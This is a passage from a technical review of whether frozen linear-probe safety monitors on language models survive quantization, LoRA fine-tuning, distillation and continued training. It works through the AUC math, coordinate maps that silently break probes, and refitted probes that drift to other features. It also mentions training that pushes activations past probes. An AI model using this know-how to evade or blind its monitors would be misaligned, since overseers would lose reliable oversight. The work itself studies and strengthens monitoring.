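Only 16 of the 840 quantization cells had a big drop, so quantization mostly did not affect Duan's probes, even though it changes activations systematically. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) gave the same prompts to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a model and trained a linear classifier to identify each copy from its activations. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate through the middle layers and above 80% accurate in the last third, compared with 33% for guessing.

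Duan did not test quantization below 4 bits, and the results may not hold there. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) compared a model's activations with those of its quantized copies, layer by layer, and found that the 4-bit copy kept most of their structure but the 2-bit copy lost it. The number of bits is only a rough guide, though, since *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that newer 3-bit and 4-bit methods often matched or beat an older 5-bit one. It also found that quantization can flip answers in both directions while accuracy stays the same. The verdicts of Duan's probes may have flipped in this way too, but Duan did not count flips.

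A model's behavior can also change when its internal representation barely does. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studies models that acquired a preference from training data with no visible connection to it. After 8-bit quantization, the internal direction for this preference was almost intact, but the models' behavior could diverge widely. A probe on that direction might keep reading the preference correctly and still become a worse predictor of how the model acts.

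### Low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA stands for "low-rank adaptation". For a weight matrix *W*, it trains two thin matrices *A* and *B* and uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The rank also limits the change in the matrix's output to 16 directions, but the change along those directions can still be large, and some of them can lie close to a probe's direction.

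Merging this adapter means computing *W*′ once in advance, so a merged model differs from one with a separate adapter only by rounding error. QLoRA stores *W* at 4-bit precision while training the adapter.

Duan trained three rank-16 adapters for each model: one for general instruction following, one for safe refusals, and one for removing personal data from text. The merged versions served as a check on the arithmetic. Of the cells with a big drop in either the merged or the separate version, 98% had one in both. The damage therefore comes from the new weights and not from how the engineer serves them.

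The table's LoRA and QLoRA rows are not fully comparable because the LoRA row combines three training goals and the QLoRA row covers only safe refusals. Duan does report that QLoRA was the most damaging of the twelve individual updates, but that result is based on one adapter per model. NF4 quantization alone did little harm, so the extra damage, if it is real, comes from combining fine-tuning with quantization.

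The number of cells also makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight training runs, four for each model, which Duan measured at several layers with several overlapping probes. The reported 95% interval for LoRA's rate of big drops, 40% to 47%, is too narrow because it treats the cells as independent. The contrast with quantization is much too large to depend on this. It holds in both models, and with any cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stays below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. When Duan trained the safety adapter three times from different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

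### Differences between monitors

The four monitors differed about as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates are averages over all twelve updates. A third of the cells come from quantization, which caused only 16 big drops in total, so the rates for fine-tuning alone must be 82% to 86% for personal data and 8% to 12% for refusal.

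Duan suggests that part of the first monitor's trouble comes from training that targets what it detects, since one adapter taught the models to remove personal data. This can explain only a small part of it. The privacy adapter, separate and merged, accounts for 120 of this monitor's 420 fine-tuning cells. Even if all 120 had a big drop, at least 224 of the other 300 did too, and their training had nothing to do with personal data. The monitor also started with the lowest AUC, so it had the least room to fall before an operational failure, but its median loss was also the largest.

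The refusal monitor's labels describe whether a prompt is safe or unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. The monitor's stability therefore may not support Duan's conclusion that retraining a behavior need not make its monitor stale. A probe that predicted the model's own refusals might have done worse after refusal training.

The prompts, a public collection called XSTest, may also favor stability. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses the same prompts to test probes after much heavier retraining. That retraining rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC of frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. So the amount of retraining alone doesn't predict how much a probe degrades, and a result on XSTest may not carry over to other concepts.

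### Drift or erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the model now encodes the concept differently (drift) or because the concept is no longer readable (erasure). To distinguish the two, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. For example, if a frozen probe's AUC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.72, recovering 98% of the loss would bring the new probe's AUC to about 0.847. So in most of these cells the labels were still readable, and the frozen probe had failed only because of drift.

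This shows that the weight change didn't erase everything that predicts the labels, but it may still have erased the intended feature. There were no prompts on which intent and vocabulary disagree, so the new harmfulness probes may have learned to detect alarming words instead. A repair experiment gives better evidence for drift, because mapping the activations back into the old coordinates rescued all 111 stale probes without changing the probes or using labels. It still doesn't show that the probes detected the intended feature in the first place.

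Duan also checked whether the losses were limited to probes at the end of the prompt. In 12 cells, probes on the model's response lost more AUC than probes on the prompt (0.082 compared with 0.030). One possible reason, suggested by Khatri's results, is that a fine-tuned model may write different responses, so the probe's input reflects new text as well as new weights.

### Crossing old and new models with old and new probes

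Fine-tuning did much less damage to a truth probe in models trained to play historical characters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA to play characters such as Charles Darwin, using 300 questions and answers for each. After training, the models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues investigated whether the training had also changed what the models represented as true.

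For each of 30 characters, they trained a new truth probe on the fine-tuned model, using the same statements as for the old probe, and then applied both probes to both models. These are the average scores over 14,400 statements at layer 30, where a higher score means "more likely true".

| | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

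The score drops by 0.715 from the old probe on the old model to the new probe on the new model. Comparing only these two pairings can't separate the effect of the model from that of the probe, but the full design can. Fine-tuning the model lowers the score by 0.320, averaged over the two probes, and replacing the probe lowers it by 0.395, averaged over the two models. If the effects were additive, the new probe on the new model would score −1.242 − 0.426 = −1.668. The actual score is 0.062 higher, so whether a probe comes from the model it reads makes little difference to the average score.

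The two probes also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.97, or an angle of 14°. On the Darwin model, they ranked the statements almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Both probes were trained on the same statements, so differences between training samples cannot explain the angle between them.

The average scores don't measure how well either probe separates true statements from false ones. If true statements scored lower and false statements scored higher by the same amount, the average would stay the same but the AUC would fall. The new probes were about 96% accurate on plain statements, so truth was still readable, but the frozen probe's accuracy on the fine-tuned models is missing.

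Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probes on plain text but used them to score statements in a chat format. In a separate check on the original model, they found that such probes rank chat-formatted statements no better than chance at layers 24 to 30, though they work well at layer 56. The four averages come from layer 30, so they may be poor measures of truth. The cosine is less affected because it compares two probes trained on plain text.

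At layer 56, the average cosine between old and new probes was only 0.82 (an angle of 35°) for the same kind of role-play training. It was 0.40 (66°) for a more thorough method that trains a model on a written description of a character and on its own reflections in that role. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. After this training, the cosine was 0.58 for Llama at layer 56 and 0.35 and 0.49 for two Qwen models. They contrast these values with the 0.97 for role-play, which was measured at layer 30. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine was 0.82 for role-play and 0.58 for emergent misalignment, a smaller difference in the same direction.

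### Probes that move between sibling models

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether a probe could transfer between models that had learned the same thing in different ways. They used LoRA to train 20 versions of Qwen3-8B on a game in which the model has a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and must not say it. "Cooperative" versions gave hints about the word, while "strict" versions refused attempts to extract it. For each word, they trained two versions of each type, one only on the game and the other on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation.

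The probes had to identify the secret word from the activations during the model's reply, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva trained each probe under one protocol, one training mix and one of four kinds of prompt, such as asking for a hint or telling the model to think of the word without revealing it. They tested each probe in the other 15 combinations, at four layers, and report strong transfer across many of them. A probe that worked for only one kind of prompt, or only one way of learning the secret, could not have transferred this widely.

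It is harder to tell whether the probes detect the secret word or some other feature that identifies the model. Within one protocol and training mix, each word belongs to exactly one model. If only the kind of prompt changes between training and testing, the same five models appear in both, so a probe that distinguishes the models will succeed without detecting any word. A related test suggests this could be happening. Probes with six options, the five words and the unmodified model, were over 98% accurate even while the models answered questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", for which the word is irrelevant. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that stable signatures of the individual models may contribute to these results.

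Transfer between protocols or training mixes is more informative, because the probe is then tested on models it wasn't trained on and can't rely on features unique to one training run. But the models that share a secret word also trained on overlapping examples, since the strict training data added refusals to the cooperative data. The probe could therefore be detecting a trace of the shared examples rather than the word itself. Testing it on a model whose secret word changes with the prompt would distinguish these explanations, because the word would vary while the weights stayed fixed.

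The design also doesn't test what Duan tested, which is whether a probe trained on the original model still works after the model is updated. The original Qwen has no secret word, so no probe for the word could be trained on it and then frozen. The study's main subject, the activation oracle, comes closer to such a test. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One trained only on the original Qwen named the secret word in 94% of cases when applied to cooperative models that had been trained only on the game, though hints in those models' replies may have helped somewhat.

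Oracles trained on a model with the same secret word did much worse, at 35%, while those trained on a model with a different word reached 71%. Probes could still read the word from the failing oracles' activations, so the information was present but the oracles had learned not to output it. As with Jayabahu's probes trained only on conversations with allies, the performance of a reader trained on the changed model was a poor upper bound on the performance of one trained earlier.

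## Why do some changes to a model disturb a probe and others not?

A linear probe's scores change only when activations move along the probe's direction, and its AUC falls only if that movement brings the two classes' scores closer together or spreads out the scores within each class. The amount of training therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the AUC will fall. Training on 800,000 examples rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by more than 30° but barely lowered the AUC of frozen probes, while training on 256 examples lowered the AUC of other probes for the same prompts by nearly 0.10.

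### From a weight change to a score change

Let θ stand for all the weights of a network. If engineers change them by a small amount δθ, the activation changes by about

Δ*h* ≈ *J*δθ

where *J* is the derivative of the activation with respect to the weights. It lists how much each entry of the activation changes per unit of change in each weight. A frozen probe's score therefore changes by

Δ*s* = *w*·Δ*h* ≈ *w*·*J*δθ

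The equality is exact because the probe is linear. The only approximation is replacing Δ*h* with *J*δθ, which becomes less accurate as δθ grows. The consequences below follow from the exact equality, so they also hold for large updates.

Moving an activation at right angles to *w* does not change the probe's score. For a probe with *w* = (2, −1), an update that moves an activation by (1, 2) changes the score by 2 − 2 = 0. An update that moves it by (0.4, −0.2), only a fifth as far, raises the score by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically has only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length along *w*.

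This may partly explain why quantization does so little harm, since there is no obvious reason for its rounding errors to line up with a probe. Fine-tuning changes the weights to improve performance on the training examples, so it can shift many activations in the same direction.

Movement along *w* is also harmless to AUC if it is the same for every prompt, since the order of the scores does not change (although a monitor with a fixed threshold may then flag different prompts). A useful summary of how well a probe separates two classes is

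*d*′ = (mean positive score − mean negative score) / spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class. Suppose the means are 3 apart and the spread is 1, so *d*′ = 3. If an update lowers every positive score by 0.5 and raises every negative score by 0.5, *d*′ falls to 2. If it instead adds random variation with a spread of 1 to every score, the means stay where they are, but the total spread rises to √2 and *d*′ falls to 2.1. An update can therefore damage a probe without moving either class as a whole.

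### How much a rotation costs

Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with spread σ, and the two means are *d*′σ apart. Pick one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their scores is also Gaussian, with mean *d*′σ and spread √2σ, because the variances add. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

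where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Now suppose the activations of the two classes form round clouds, with spread σ in every direction, and the probe points from one center to the other. An update then rotates the line between the centers by an angle θ. Only the part of the line that still lies along *w* affects the scores, and its length is cos θ times the original distance. The clouds are round, so the spread along *w* is still σ, and the result is

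new *d*′ = *d*′ cos θ

The table applies this rule to a probe with *d*′ = 3 and to a weaker one with *d*′ = 1.81.

| Rotation | Separation kept | AUC, starting from *d*′ = 3 | AUC, starting from *d*′ = 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.983 | 0.900 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.967 | 0.866 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.856 | 0.739 |
| 80° | 17% | 0.644 | 0.588 |

A rotation of 30° lowers the weaker probe's AUC by twice as much as the stronger probe's, even though both lose the same share of their separation. This makes AUC losses hard to compare between monitors. Under the formula above, the median AUCs that Duan reports before and after updates imply that the refusal monitor kept about 92% of its separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes monitors about 88%, and the personal-data monitor about 68%. The first three monitors lost similar shares of their separation, although their median AUC losses differed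 almost fivefold. The conversion is rough because it uses medians and assumes Gaussian scores, but it suggests that only the personal-data monitor was unusually fragile.

Real clouds are rarely round, so the loss usually depends on their spread in each direction as well as on the angle. Suppose the centers are 3 apart and a rotation of 30° moves part of that difference into a second direction. If the spread along *w* is 1, the frozen probe has a *d*′ of 2.6 regardless of the spread in the second direction. If the second spread is also 1, the best new probe reaches 3, so the frozen probe keeps 87% of the available separation. If it is 5, the second direction is too noisy to help much, and the frozen probe keeps 99%. If it is 0.5, a new probe could reach nearly 4, and the frozen probe keeps only 65%.

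### Large rotations with small losses

Tsatsos compared rotations with actual losses in four pretrained base models, each of which has two successors. One is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, meaning it fine-tuned the base on about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The other is the original developer's chat model. Tsatsos trained a logistic-regression probe for unsafe requests on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors.

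The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with the same alarming words. For example, the question about killing a Python process is paired with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so the training data included no prompts of the test group's type. The rotation is the angle between the base model's "safety direction" and the successor's, where each direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. In the table, "separation kept" is the frozen probe's *d*′ divided by the *d*′ of the successor's own probe.

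| Base model and successor | Rotation | AUC on base | Change in AUC | Separation kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | −0.003 | 98% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | −0.011 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | +0.003 | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | +0.010 | 95% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | −0.006 | 91% | 83% |
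| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | +0.017 | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | +0.027 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | +0.006 | 99% | 96% |

The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. A change in AUC can also mislead. The frozen probe's AUC rose more on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B than on any other successor, yet the probe kept only 88% of the available separation. Safe and unsafe prompts were more clearly separated in this successor than in the base model, so the successor's own probe reached an AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.926 for the frozen probe. In all eight cases, the successor's own probe had a higher AUC than the frozen probe, by 0.006 to 0.033.

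Under distillation, the frozen probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than cos θ predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, *w*. A logistic-regression probe does not usually point exactly along the safety direction, so the safety direction can rotate around *w* without changing the angle between them. A noisy second direction, as in the example with a spread of 5, would have the same effect. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because it was found in four models and did not hold for the chat successors.

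Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Most came from arbitrary ways of splitting the eight groups in half. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all of the arbitrary splits in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Correcting for sampling noise changed the cosines by at most 0.03, so noise does not explain these angles.

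The test could have missed a small loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight training sets overlap. Results on OR-Bench, a second collection whose prompts the probes had never seen, are somewhat reassuring, with AUC changes from −0.015 to +0.053.

A steady AUC doesn't show what the probes detect. On XSTest, the best classifier given only the text, as short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful, the classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.03 better than the classifier. The base models' probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The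 probes therefore respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

### Angles need common coordinates

An angle between directions in two models is meaningful only if both directions are expressed in the same units. Many probes first divide each entry of the activation by its standard deviation. Suppose the first entry has a standard deviation of 1 in both models, while the second has 10 in the old model and 5 in the new one. Two probes with the same weights, (1, 1), then correspond to the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2) in the original activations, which are 5.6° apart.

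Without scaling, the cosine between the two safety directions for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which groups were in the training set, because a few entries with very large values dominated it. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations instead changed the average cosines by at most 0.013, so the finding of a rotation does not depend on which of the two scalings is used.

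### The same outputs from different activations

Common units are not enough if two models store the same information in different coordinates. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation *h* by an output matrix Λ to get a score for every possible next token. Choose any invertible matrix *A* and build a second model with

*h*′ = *Ah* and Λ′ = Λ*A*<sup>−1</sup>

The changed model's outputs are Λ′*h*′ = Λ*A*<sup>−1</sup>*Ah* = Λ*h*, the same as before for every input. But the frozen probe now computes *w*·*Ah*. If *A* swaps an entry for truth with an entry for formality, a truth probe now measures formality. If *A* reverses every sign, an AUC of 0.98 becomes 0.02. No test of the model's behavior could reveal either failure, because the outputs are unchanged. Anyone who knows *A* can repair the probe by replacing *w* with (*A*<sup>−1</sup>)<sup>T</sup>*w*, which gives every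 input its old score.

Duan argues that quantization disturbs a probe only mildly because, unlike fine-tuning, it aims to preserve what the model computes from its inputs. But preserving the outputs can't be sufficient, since the map *A* preserves them perfectly and still ruins the probe. It probably matters more that quantization keeps every weight close to its old value, and so leaves the information in its old coordinates.

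Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that such maps are the only possibility at the final layer. If two models give the same output scores for every input, their final activations span all dimensions, and both output matrices have full rank, then exactly one invertible matrix relates the two sets of activations. If the output layer also adds a constant to each score, the relation can include a shift:

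*h*′ = *Ah* + *c*

This is called an affine map. When the outputs agree only approximately, the relation between the activations is also approximate. The exact result covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that the middle layers, which many probes read, may follow weaker or more complicated rules.

No fixed probe keeps working after every affine map, but a type of probe can be closed under these maps, meaning that any probe of that type can be replaced by another of the same type that gives the same scores in the new coordinates. Lee and Kondor identified all such types among continuous probes that form a linear space with finitely many adjustable parameters. Apart from the type containing only the probe that always outputs zero, they are exactly the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with an offset are the degree 1 case.

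Probes that use only a few chosen entries or terms lack this property. In a regression test with 20 random affine maps, Lee and Kondor rewrote a full quadratic probe for the new coordinates, and its outputs matched the old ones to within rounding error. A probe limited to 50 terms selected in the old coordinates always did far worse than predicting the average.

Even if an equivalent linear probe exists after an update, training may not find it. Suppose the average difference between two classes is (1, 0.1), where the 0.1 comes from a chance imbalance in the examples. If an update multiplies the second entry by 10, a new difference-of-means probe has the direction (1, 1). Its score in terms of the old activation is now *h*<sub>1</sub> + 10*h*<sub>2</sub> instead of *h*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*h*<sub>2</sub>, so it depends mostly on the accidental feature. A rotation would not cause this problem.

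### Which maps normalization allows

*ARO* (2026) points out that a rotation inside a network preserves the outputs only if the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix all share it. Normalization steps, which rescale the activation before each attention or MLP part, further restrict which rotations are possible.

Models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that rotation does not interfere with the division because it preserves the activation's length. The gains are an obstacle because each belongs to one particular entry. If engineers first fold the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, any rotation leaves the outputs unchanged. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the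 gains stay in place and distinguish every pair of entries, the only rotations or reflections left are those that reorder the entries and flip some of their signs.

LayerNorm, an alternative, first subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from every other direction. For example, subtracting the mean turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). Flipping the second sign before the subtraction gives (2, −2), while flipping it afterwards gives (1, 1). Sweeney showed that LayerNorm therefore allows only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once. Here too, a rewrite restores the other rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) expresses LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction of the mean into neighbouring matrices.

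Even the restricted maps can ruin a probe unless its direction undergoes the same map. Sweeney applied random maps of this kind to seven networks, and the outputs changed by no more than about 0.0001. But if someone reorders the entries of a probe's direction correctly and omits the random sign flips, the cosine between the result and the correct direction is zero on average.

Ordinary training does not seem to scramble coordinates like this, presumably because it starts from the parent's weights. Sweeney matched the entries of related models by how strongly their values correlated. Between models with the same base, 96% to 100% of entries matched the entry in the same position. The figure was 100% between DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model and its parent, but only 0.2% between the distilled model and a Qwen model from an earlier generation. An entry can change considerably and still correlate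 best with the entry in the same position, so these results are compatible with the rotations that Tsatsos measured.

A frozen probe is thus more likely to work on a model's successor than on an unrelated model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length but were trained separately. The probes did no better than chance.

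### Why light fine-tuning can do more damage than distillation

The same paper also tested frozen probes on XSTest, after much lighter training than distillation. It fine-tuned the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to refuse a harmful request. With eight examples per step, 256 examples amount to only 32 steps. The probes' AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.098 on the smaller model and by 0.048 to 0.081 on the larger one. Doubling the number of examples did not consistently increase the drop, and with LoRA both models' probes lost less AUC after 512 examples than after 256.

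Duan's refusal monitor uses XSTest as well, so three studies have tested frozen probes on the same prompts with different results.

| | Tsatsos | *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* | Duan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the change | Pretrained base | Chat model | Chat model |
| Training | Distillation or chat training | Refusals | Instructions, refusals or privacy |
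| Tokens the probe reads | Average of the last 8 | Last | Last |
| Layers | Best layer on the training prompts | Average over 6 fixed layers | Same 6 layers |
| Change in AUC | −0.011 to +0.027 | −0.098 to −0.048 | Median between −0.010 and −0.001 |

Duan's range comes from the repair experiment, which covered three of the updates.

The last two columns agree in prompts, layers and token position, and both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so none of these can explain why their results differ. The adapters' different training data may matter, and so may the choice of average, since a few bad layers affect a mean more than a median. When *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* quantized the 3B model to 4 bits, its probes lost 0.036 on average, but one layer accounted for most of the loss. Duan's median was small even though 9 of the 54 refusal cells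 in the repair experiment were stale enough to need repair.

The choice of baseline explains part of the gap between Tsatsos and the refusal experiment. Tsatsos's successor models separated the classes more clearly than their base models did, which offset some of the frozen probes' losses. The frozen probes fell short of the successors' own probes by up to 0.033, which is closer to the losses after refusal training but still smaller than any of them.

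Layer choice probably explains some of the remaining difference. Tsatsos picked the layer where the classes were easiest to separate, and the same disturbance lowers AUC less there. The six fixed layers include early ones that may separate the classes less well. But when Tsatsos applied difference-of-means probes at every layer of every network, the largest AUC loss was only 0.030, so layer choice is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

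Token position is a plausible cause that none of the three studies isolated. The model starts its reply from the last token of the prompt, so refusal training may change the activation there more than elsewhere. If the disturbances at different tokens are independent, averaging over eight tokens would also shrink them by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that the last position is easy to disturb. It trained probes at the last token under one prompt, where their F1 scores were 0.77 to 0.83. The scores fell to between 0.16 and 0.73 on activations from prompts adapted by training, and padding of the same length degraded the probes similarly. However, those experiments changed the input, not the model's weights.

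The content of the training may matter more than its amount. Refusal training teaches a model to respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, so it could move the two classes differently, which would change *d*′. Distillation on reasoning examples may move them in more similar ways. This is conjecture, and Tsatsos's results on chat models count against it, because chat training normally includes refusals and the probes still worked afterward. But Tsatsos gave those models raw text without the usual chat format, which may have left their refusal behavior partly inactive.

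A feature's narrowness may explain why Duan's personal-data monitor did so much worse than the others, though it cannot explain different results on the same prompts. Duan suggests that a narrow feature, such as whether a text contains a specific phone number, may lie along directions in which activations vary little, so that fine-tuning displaces it more easily. Suppose such a feature separates the class means by 0.3 with a spread of 0.1. Additional variation of 0.1 would reduce its *d*′ from 3 to 2.1, but would hardly affect a broad feature with a gap of 30 and a spread of 10.

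A direct test would apply two frozen probes, one for the last token and one for the average of the last eight, to the distilled and refusal-trained models. If both probes used the same layers and chat format, any remaining difference would have to come from the training.

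## What happens when small changes add up over training?

Thousands of training steps can make a frozen probe inaccurate even if no single step moves the activations noticeably. Training a new probe at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) keeps accuracy higher, but the new probe may read a different feature without any drop in accuracy. Even if a probe keeps reading the same feature, further training can change how the model uses that feature.

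### Why small steps can add up to a large change

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, derive a limit on how far one training step can move an activation. In plain gradient descent, a step changes the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient, which gives the direction in which the training error changes fastest. Suppose the gradient is never longer than *G*, and a weight change of length 1 never moves the activation by more than *L*. One step then changes the weights by at most η*G*, and so moves the activation by at most η*LG*. For any small distance ε,

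if η < ε/(*LG*), one step moves the activation by less than ε

If each step moves the activation by less than ε, then *T* steps move it by less than *T*ε, because the total movement can't exceed the sum of the individual movements. Suppose ε is 0.01% of the activation's original length. The limit is then 1% of that length after 100 steps and 100% after 10,000. After 20,000 steps it is 200%, which would allow the activation to point in the opposite direction. Pretraining can take far more steps, such as 143,000 for the Pythia family of open models.

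The activation may move much less than this. If every step pointed in an independent random direction, the typical distance after 10,000 steps would be √10,000 × 0.01%, or 1%. But training steps all reduce the same error, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out like random ones. The result is compatible with 10,000 steps barely affecting a probe or making it fail completely. Xu and colleagues use the result only to justify comparing neighbouring checkpoints, and they acknowledge that real training may not meet its assumptions.

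### What a refitted probe can hide

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint of a reinforcement-learning run. The prompts assign a task to each of several names, add distracting text and then ask for one name's task. Each probe must identify that task from the activation at the end of the question. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4% for the frozen probe and to 79.2% for the refitted one.

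Refitting recovered about half of the loss, much less than the 98% of lost AUC that Duan's new probes typically recovered after a single update. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap between the two probes does not distinguish drift from erasure. A refitted probe can also switch to another feature that predicts the labels, as Duan's new harmfulness probes may have done.

This can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose intent and alarming vocabulary always agree in the training data. The network stores intent in the first entry of its activation, as +1.5 or −1.5, and vocabulary in the second, as +0.5 or −0.5, with random variation of spread 1 in both. The best linear probe is *w* = (1.5, 0.5), which relies mostly on intent. Further training gradually swaps the two strengths, making intent ±0.5 and vocabulary ±1.5. The best probe is now (0.5, 1.5).

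The table shows how often each probe identifies intent correctly, first on examples like those in the training data and then on examples where intent and vocabulary don't match.

| Probe | Cues agree | Cues disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, original model | 94% | 90% |
| Frozen probe, later model | 83% | 50% |
| Refitted probe, later model | 94% | 10% |

If the strengths change but the sum of their squares stays the same, the refitted probe is 94% accurate at every checkpoint, even as it turns from an intent probe into a vocabulary probe. Its makers couldn't detect the change from its accuracy. The frozen probe's accuracy on ordinary examples does fall, which would warn them that something had changed.

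Probe directions can change a lot during training while the classes stay separable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes refitted during fine-tuning rotated by up to about 90°, although that training was designed to push activations across the probes' boundaries.

### Following a feature through pretraining

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Tiwari and colleagues used to examine a truth probe, offer another way to follow a feature. They learn their dictionary from the activations themselves, without labelled examples. Feature *i* has an encoder direction *e*<sub>i</sub>, which detects it, and a decoder direction *d*<sub>i</sub>, which adds it back:

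*f*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, *e*<sub>i</sub>·*h* + *b*<sub>i</sub>)

*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub>

The first line is the score of a linear probe with negative values set to zero, so the encoder amounts to thousands of unlabelled probes. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the *f*<sub>i</sub>, which keeps most of them at zero for any one activation. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

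If researchers train a separate SAE on each checkpoint, feature 500 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 500 in the next. Matching features afterwards is error-prone because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. SAE-Track, a method by Xu and colleagues, instead starts each SAE from the trained SAE of the previous checkpoint. Features keep their numbers from one checkpoint to the next, and the later SAEs need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

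Xu and colleagues applied this mainly to layer 4 of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Features for single words, such as "century", were present from the start, while features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. They call a feature "formed" once it has a meaning it keeps until the end of training. They found that the decoder directions of many formed features kept changing until late in training. A frozen probe on such a feature could therefore become inaccurate even though the feature still meant the same thing.

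It is hard to tell how much of this movement comes from the network. Xu and colleagues checked that the features' eventual convergence was not just a product of their method. But an SAE can also shift a little whenever it trains further, and this should be measured by continuing to train it on an unchanged checkpoint. People judged whether a feature's meaning stayed the same by reading the examples that activated it most strongly, so they could have missed subtler changes. Some features kept their number but changed meaning entirely, which is also a risk with refitted probes.

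### One dictionary for all checkpoints

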